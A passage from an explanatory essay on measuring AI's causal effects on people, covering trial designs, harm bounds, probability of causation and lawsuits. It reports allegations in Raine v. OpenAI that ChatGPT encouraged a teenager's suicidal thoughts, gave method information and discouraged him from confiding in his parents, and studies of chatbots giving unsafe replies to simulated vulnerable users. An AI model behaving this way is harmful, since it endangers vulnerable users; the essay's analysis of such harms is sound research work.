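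Researchers can also measure spillover directly. They could randomly assign some classes to use no AI and others to have a random half of the pupils use it. If pupils without AI score lower in the mixed classes than in the AI-free ones, their classmates' use is probably the reason.

### Inviting people to use it

An encouragement design does not require anybody to give up AI. Researchers invite a random half of the students to use it, perhaps with a free account and a short lesson, and leave the others alone. Suppose that 80% of the invited students and 40% of the uninvited ones use the AI, and that the invited students score 0.08 SD lower on average. Both groups should contain the same mix of people:

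| Type of student | Share | If invited | If not invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would use AI anyway | 40% | Uses it | Uses it |
| Moved by the invitation | 40% | Uses it | Does not use it |
| Would not use it either way | 20% | Does not use it | Does not use it |

The invitation changes only what the middle group does, so the whole difference must come from them:

−0.08 / (0.80 − 0.40) = −0.2 SD

The division is valid under these conditions:

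- Chance alone decides who gets an invitation.
- The invitation makes a real difference to how many people use the AI.
- It affects scores only by changing whether someone uses the AI.
- It does not put off anyone who would otherwise have used the AI.
- One student's invitation does not affect another student's score.

The third condition can easily fail with AI because people can use it a little or a lot. Suppose the invitation also leads students who would have used AI anyway to use it more, and this extra use lowers each one's outcome by 0.05 SD. These students make up 40% of the group, so they account for 0.02 of the 0.08 SD drop. The effect on the students who started using AI because of the invitation is then −0.06 / 0.4 = −0.15 SD, not −0.2. The fifth condition rules out spillover, so the division would also be invalid if the invitation changed how a teacher runs the class.

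Even when the division is valid, the −0.2 SD applies only to students whose AI use changed because of the invitation, not to the keenest users, who would have used AI anyway. The division also magnifies random error. If chance could easily shift the 0.08 by 0.06 in either direction, it could shift the −0.2 by 0.15.

Randomly inviting some students to use AI becomes a much less precise way to measure its effects as AI spreads. If 95% of uninvited students already use AI, an invitation can change whether at most 5% of students use it. To estimate the effect of AI use, researchers then have to divide the difference in outcomes between the two groups by 0.05 or less, which multiplies any chance error by at least 20. The first trial of *Sesame Street* failed because too many uninvited children watched the show anyway. Researchers could instead pay a random group to use less AI, but the results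 would apply only to people who will cut down for money, and would show only what happens when they cut down while everyone else keeps using AI.

### Students from before ChatGPT

Students who left school before November 2022 had no ChatGPT, and neither did their friends or teachers. This makes them the comparison group closest to a world in which AI never arrived. But they differ from today's students in everything else that has changed since, including the effects of the pandemic.

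In the ALEKS study, Rismanchian and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing word problems with graphing problems. They assume that the gap between the two would have continued as before without chatbots. Study-time records going back to 2015 mostly support this assumption. College students had been getting about 0.7% slower each quarter at word problems relative to graphing problems, so the earlier trend can't explain why they then sped up. ALEKS also did not add its own AI tutor.

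The evidence about learning is weaker. The test answers go back only to mid-2020, so every earlier student in the comparison studied during or soon after the school closures. The test answers and study times also come from different sets of students, and nobody recorded who used AI. The study therefore can't show that the students who rushed their homework also did badly in the test.

The fall from 80% to 60% correct in FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* probably overstates the loss. A fall that large would cut the odds of a correct answer by more than 60%. The paper's estimate is a 25% cut in the odds, which implies a fall from 80% to about 75%.

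The comparison would also miss spillover that affected both kinds of problem, such as teachers preparing worse lessons on every topic. Newer AI systems can read graphs and operate a web browser, so graphing problems may soon stop being a useful comparison.

### Bans and withdrawals

When a government blocks an AI for a whole country, people in similar countries can serve as a baseline. On 31 March 2023 Italy banned ChatGPT over data privacy, and OpenAI blocked users there. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares the weekly activity of Italian programmers before, during and after the ban with that of programmers in France and Portugal. The comparison works only if activity in the three countries would have followed similar trends without the ban, and if Italians actually stopped using ChatGPT.

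Many people in Italy probably kept using ChatGPT after it was banned there. According to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Italian searches for VPNs, which can hide the country a user is in, jumped on the first working day after the ban and returned to normal over the next three days. Use of Tor, another way around such blocks, rose too. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a sizeable fall in output that soon disappeared, and concluded that users had found ways around the ban. A researcher who looked only at the month as a whole might have decided that ChatGPT made no difference to people's work.

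Outages are harder to get around because the service is down for everyone. They can show whether people can work without AI today, but they usually last only hours, and people need much longer to recover a skill or a friendship. Comparing people who get a product early with people who get it later is better for studying slow influence, as Facebook's spread from college to college allowed. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thinks researchers underuse gradual product launches. These comparisons work only if the company chooses who gets the product first for reasons unrelated to how those people were already changing.

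By 2026, people who lost one AI could use another. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and had to withdraw it later that month because of an American export control order. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses the withdrawal as a natural experiment on programmers. They switched to other models, so the study has no period without AI. Those models may also have differed in speed and usage limits, so the study estimates the overall effect of losing Fable 5 and getting it back.

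### An older AI as the baseline

Comparing two versions of an AI avoids the problem of people refusing to work without one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, so nobody could withhold a task. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

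An AI's current version is the right baseline for deciding whether to upgrade, or whether a company should release a new version. Comparing the two doesn't show whether either is better than no AI.

A series of such comparisons can also hide a large change. If each new version of a tutor lowered pupils' unaided scores by 0.03 SD compared with the version before, each trial would show a loss too small to worry about, but the total after five versions would be 0.15 SD. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts calls this a "boiling frog" problem. A company could avoid it by keeping an old version available and testing each new one against it, though pupils might not want to use a version that is five years old.

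### Simulated people

Researchers can observe a simulated person's outcome both with and without an influence, which Holland said is impossible with a real person. They save a conversation, change one message and run it again.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with conditions such as depression or mania in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Another model scored how concerning each chatbot reply was, from 1 to 10. When a reply scored 7 or more, the researchers continued the conversation twice, once with that reply and once with a safer version. Across 482 conversations, the chatbot's next five replies scored about 0.4 points lower on average after the safer version, and the difference did not fade significantly.

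This is good evidence that one bad reply makes later ones worse. To learn anything about people, we have to assume that the simulated users react as real ones would. Clinicians rated most exchanges as plausible, but a message can sound plausible even if a real patient would have closed the app by then. The simulated users also had instructions to draw out unsafe replies. The scores measure the chatbot's behaviour rather than anyone's health, which is partly why Weilnhammer and colleagues warn against using them to predict risk for individuals.

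Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, simulated 432 relationships between an AI companion and a user aged between 3 and 29. Each lasted 30 simulated days, and a model scored the safety of the companion's behaviour every day. By the last day, the average score had stayed at or above the first day's in only 47% of the relationships. Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests make companions look safer than they are.

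However, the researchers use the first day's score as their baseline, which is only a starting measurement. If a companion's scores varied at random without getting worse overall, the average would still be below the first day's score about half the time. Comparing the first five days with the last five would better test whether the companion's behaviour deteriorates. To estimate the companion's influence on a child, the researchers would also need to simulate the same child living through the same 30 days without the companion. That simulation would be easy to run, but the result would depend on how well a language model can predict a child's development.

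## Can anyone say what an AI did to one particular person?

Researchers can rarely say with any certainty what an AI did to one particular person, because even a good trial gives only an average effect. They can still put limits on how many people an AI harmed, and on how likely it is that the AI caused one person's trouble.

### How many people an average can hide

Take an exam that 50% of pupils pass without an AI tutor and 60% pass with it, in a randomised trial so large that luck plays no part. Each pupil belongs in one row of this table, but the trial doesn't show which. The last two columns give the most favourable and the least favourable way to fill the rows:

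| Type of pupil | Without AI | With AI | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes either way | Pass | Pass | 50% | 10% |
| Helped | Fail | Pass | 10% | 50% |
| Harmed | Pass | Fail | 0% | 40% |
| Fails either way | Fail | Fail | 40% | 0% |

Both columns produce exactly the same trial result. The share harmed can't exceed 40%, because every harmed pupil fails with the AI and only 40% of pupils do. It also can't exceed the 50% who pass without the AI, but that limit is looser. It can be zero because the pass rate went up. If the rate had instead fallen from 60% to 50%, the AI must have harmed at least 10%. With p₀ for the pass rate without AI and p₁ for the rate with it:

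max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

(The two tutors with the same pass rate, one of which harmed nobody and the other 10% of students, both fit within these limits.)

*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits the limits to work by Gadbury and colleagues in 2004. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that even unlimited data cannot replace them with an exact figure, except in special cases, such as when similar pupils all pass or all fail without the AI. But knowing more about each pupil can narrow them a lot. Suppose that half the pupils have high starting measurements and half have low ones. These two sets of results both average out to 50% without AI and 60% with it:

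| Pass rate of pupils who started high | Pass rate of pupils who started low | Share harmed overall |
|---|---|---|
| 90% without AI, 95% with | 10% without AI, 25% with | 0 to 7.5% |
| 90% without AI, 80% with | 10% without AI, 40% with | 5% to 15% |

In the bottom row, the AI must have harmed some of the stronger pupils, which the overall pass rate conceals.

A researcher could get an exact answer by assuming that the AI harms nobody, which would make the share harmed zero and the share helped 10%. This is a poor assumption when the question is whether the AI harms anyone. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) notes that estimating the share who benefit requires strong, untestable assumptions of this kind, even with data from a randomised trial, and that people often overlook this.

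Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, suggest comparing a trial with what happens when people choose for themselves, which can sometimes show that the assumption of no harm is false. If the AI harmed nobody, pupils left to choose would pass at a rate between 50% and 60%. If 65% of them passed, when only 60% would pass if everyone used the AI, then at least 5% must be pupils who passed without it and would have failed with it. A rate of 55% would not show whether the AI harmed anyone.

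### From a risk ratio to one person's case

Lawsuits usually start from somebody who used the AI and came to harm. The probability of causation is the chance that the harm would not have happened without the exposure, given that both did happen. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 companion chatbot users are depressed after a year, compared with 100 of 1,000 similar people who didn't use one. The risk ratio (RR) is 1.5. If there is no confounding, about 100 of the users would have been depressed anyway, so the chatbot accounts for at least 50 of the 150 cases, or a third. In general:

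probability of causation ≥ 1 − 1/RR

A ratio of 2 gives at least a half, and a ratio of 3 gives at least two-thirds.

The true share can be higher because the chatbot may also have prevented some cases. If it kept 40 people from becoming depressed, it must have caused 90 of the 150 cases, or 60%. The two totals are also consistent with it having caused all 150 and prevented 100. Tian and Pearl show that the formula gives the exact probability only if the exposure never prevents the outcome.

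Timing is another reason. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) describes a hypothetical group of former soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 develop leukaemia, when 18 would have done so without the exposure. The radiation may have caused six cases and had nothing to do with the other 18. Or it may have contributed to all 24 by bringing each on five years early, including six that would otherwise have occurred just after the 20 years. The same figures therefore fit either a 25% or a 100% probability that the radiation contributed to a given soldier's leukaemia, and a larger study would not show which is right. A chatbot could likewise bring forward a depression that would have come anyway, and the person would lose some good years.

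Even the lower limit describes a case picked at random, not a named person. In this invented breakdown of the 2,000 people, half of each group had been depressed before:

| History | Depressed, of 500 users | Depressed, of 500 non-users | Risk ratio | Minimum probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed before | 100 | 90 | 1.1 | 10% |
| Never depressed before | 50 | 10 | 5 | 80% |
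| Everyone | 150 | 100 | 1.5 | 33% |

A minimum of one third is too low for a user with no history of depression and too high for one who has been depressed before. Dividing people further by age or by how they used the chatbot would change the figures again, and eventually the groups would be too small to be useful.

Combining a trial with records of people's own choices can occasionally show whether something caused one particular person's outcome. Tian and Pearl constructed an example in which Mr. A chose to take a drug and died. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which suggests a probability of only 12.5% that the drug killed him. But among 2,000 people who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who refused it. At the trial's rate of 14 in 1,000, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody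 had taken the drug. The refusers who died account for all 28, so everyone who chose the drug would have survived without it, and the drug did kill Mr. A. Real figures seldom give such a definite answer, and the calculation fails if the people in the trial differed from those who chose for themselves.

### Experiments on one person

For some questions, a person can be their own comparison group. In a single-person trial, which doctors call an N-of-1 trial, someone goes through periods with and without a treatment in random order. A woman who suspects that late-night chats with an AI are spoiling her sleep could set aside six pairs of weeks and toss a coin to decide which week in each pair includes the chats. If the chats made no difference, she would sleep better in the AI-free week of all six pairs in only about one in 64 trials. The average difference in her sleep between weeks with and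 without the chats estimates their effect on her, though her expectations might also affect her sleep because she knows which week is which.

The method works when an effect appears quickly and wears off quickly, but it fails when the change lasts. Omar, for example, gains one point of unaided writing skill in each week he writes for himself and none in a week when the AI drafts for him. If he starts at 50 points and alternates weekly for 12 weeks, beginning with an AI week, his skill averages 52.5 at the end of the AI weeks and 53.5 at the end of the weeks he writes for himself. The trial would show a difference of one point, yet 12 straight weeks with the AI would leave him 12 points below where he would be without it.

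If Omar compared his weekly gains instead of his weekly scores, he would find the lost point a week. To get from that to 12 points, he would have to assume that the losses keep adding up at the same rate. In drug trials, doctors leave a gap between periods so that one dose has left the body before the next begins. But a gap would not make Omar forget what he learned in the weeks without AI, or bring back a friend who stopped calling.

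He could randomise what he learns instead of when. He could let a coin toss decide which ten of 20 grammar topics he studies with the AI, then later take a test without the AI and compare his scores on the two sets. This can detect a lasting effect on particular topics, but it would miss any change in his general patience or confidence, because that would affect all 20.

### Forecasts and stand-ins

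Where no experiment is possible, a researcher can use a person's earlier path to forecast how they would have done without the AI. Suppose a boy's test scores rose by two points a month for a year, then by one point a month after he got an AI tutor. Six months later he is six points below the forecast. But if his earlier scores were so erratic that his underlying gain could have been anywhere from one to three points a month, the forecast could be wrong by six points in either direction. The forecast also assumes that nothing else changed when he got the tutor, but parents often buy a tutor because something else has changed.

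A matched comparison uses other people's later scores in place of a forecast. Often no single pupil resembles the boy closely, so researchers can combine the scores of several pupils without the AI into a weighted average, which economists call a synthetic control. For example, 60% of one classmate's scores plus 40% of another's might follow his almost exactly for two years. Researchers can then combine the classmates' later scores in the same proportions to estimate his counterfactual baseline.

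The researchers can test this by building a mixture for each of 100 pupils who never used the AI. If 30 of them also end up six points or more from their own mixtures, the boy's gap is not unusual. This check guards against overconfidence, but even a mixture that closely matches the boy's past scores can't account for later events in his life, such as a divorce or an inspiring new teacher.

### Estimating skill one person at a time

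In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much each participant in an experiment had learned. The 124 participants used five logical clues to put six objects in order. They did this alone, then for 20 minutes in one of three randomly assigned conditions, then alone again. One condition had no AI. In the other two, participants could give up 0.1 or 0.18 points to have a simulated AI, which was always right, reveal the position of one object.

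People who could buy help cheaply asked for it 6.7 times on average, against 3.3 times at the higher price. Everyone got faster with practice, but unevenly:

| Condition | People | Improvement, in correct objects per minute |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | 1.95 |
| Expensive help | 39 | 1.66 |
| Cheap help | 43 | 1.32 |

The improvement was smaller with cheap help than with no AI, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual test. Of the 124 people, 75 never asked for help, including 33 who could have. They ended up faster than those who asked, at 3.86 correct objects a minute against 3.42, but this comparison does not separate the effect of help from people's reasons for wanting it.

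Wu and colleagues then treated each person's accuracy and speed as noisy signs of an underlying ability, and modelled how that ability changed:

change in ability = average change + a × initial ability + b × share of time spent working alone + individual variation

They found that b was positive, though its plausible range only just excluded zero. One extra minute of independent work, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterwards. Once they accounted for initial ability, the number of help requests predicted nothing. They state that the link with independent work is not causal, because participants chose how long to try before asking for help.

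The model estimates each participant's change in ability, nearly always a gain, with a wide range around the estimate. This shows how much the person changed, not what the AI did to them. Someone in the cheap-help group might have gained twice as much without the AI, or half as much. To estimate that person's gain without the AI, the model would have to use data from people in the no-AI group with similar initial ability, which again gives an average. The model also doesn't predict individuals very well. Including the time spent working alone reduced the squared error in predicting people's later accuracy by about 9%, compared with a model that assumed the same expected change for everyone.

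### How courts decide

A court has to decide even when the evidence is uncertain. In an ordinary civil case, the person suing has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. The traditional test is "but for" causation, which requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. This is the counterfactual account again, and it has the same problem when two causes would each have been enough to produce the harm.

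California's "substantial factor" test partly deals with this. Under the standard instruction, jurors decide whether a reasonable person would consider that the conduct contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way. The conduct need not be the only cause, but it normally doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it. Courts make an exception when two independent causes were each sufficient to produce the harm. So jurors usually still have to imagine how the person's life would have gone without the defendant's conduct.

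Some courts have used risk ratios to decide individual cases. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes a 1982 ruling on a nerve disorder in people vaccinated against swine flu, which held that a ratio above 2 meant a better than even chance that the vaccine had caused a given case. Tian and Pearl call this rule conservative because the ratio gives only a minimum for that chance. *Epidemiological evidence in law* explains that a ratio below 2 therefore doesn't show that causation is unlikely. It adds that a ratio above 2 helps only a claimant who is typical of the group studied.

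Paying people in proportion to the probability doesn't avoid the difficulty. Greenland and Robins discuss a proposal to multiply the full award by the share of cases that the exposure caused. If the full award were $100,000, each of the 24 leukaemia patients would get $25,000 if the radiation caused only six cases, and $100,000 if it hastened them all. The court can't determine from the data which amount to pay.

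### K.G.M. v. Meta

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided a case of slow influence on one person. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social media addiction* (2026), a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta, which owns Instagram, and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million and recommended another $3 million as punishment.

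She claimed that she would otherwise have been less ill, which could be true even if she would still have been ill. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and endless feeds. The natural comparison is therefore with the same apps without those features, rather than with a childhood without social media.

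Meta replies that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". This claim about what anyone can know would apply to almost every slow influence. Meta has also argued, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms. If so, she might have watched just as much without autoplay. In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and Google said it would too.

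The verdict is evidence that a jury can be persuaded on this kind of question. It doesn't measure the effect on K.G.M., and her case can't show how many other users would have been better off.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, a defective product and negligence. They say the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their complaint that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. They are thus partly comparing what happened with what would have happened if ChatGPT had stopped those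 conversations, in which case they believe Adam would have lived.

In its answer to the lawsuit in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use. As in the table of depressed users, such a history raises the chance that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT. But it doesn't show that he would have died that April, and a vulnerable person may also be easier to harm.

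The chat logs give the court an unusually full record of the influence. Engineers could rerun the conversations with safer replies, as researchers have done with simulated patients. That would show what ChatGPT might have written next, but not what Adam would have done.

No jury has yet had to choose between these accounts. A San Francisco judge joined the Raines' case with 12 others for shared proceedings (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The families were still pursuing their claims at the start of December (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*).

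### How many crises would there have been anyway?

People sometimes treat the number of chatbot users in crisis as a measure of what chatbots do to them. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

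The figures are alarming, but they need to be compared with an expected rate. In the 2023 US National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them was planning suicide for only one week, the share in any given week would be about 0.03%, and OpenAI's figure would be more than five times as high. If the planning lasted six weeks on average, the weekly share would be 0.16%, about the same as OpenAI's. The comparison is also inexact because ChatGPT's users include teenagers and people in many other countries, and not everyone with such thoughts types them into a chatbot.

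People in distress may seek out ChatGPT, so a suicide rate above the expected one would not show that ChatGPT was the cause. An encouragement design, which randomly invites some people to use a chatbot, would address that problem for groups, but suicide is so rare that the study would need an enormous number of people. Even if the rate matched the expected one, ChatGPT could be talking some people out of suicide while making others worse. Lawsuits can't show how these effects balance, because the people it helped have no reason to sue.

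About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, roughly 70,000 of 800 million ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. If it raised the rate by 1%, about 700 more would die each year. Yet the risk ratio would be only 1.01, and for any one death, the formula would show only that the chance ChatGPT caused it was at least about 1%.
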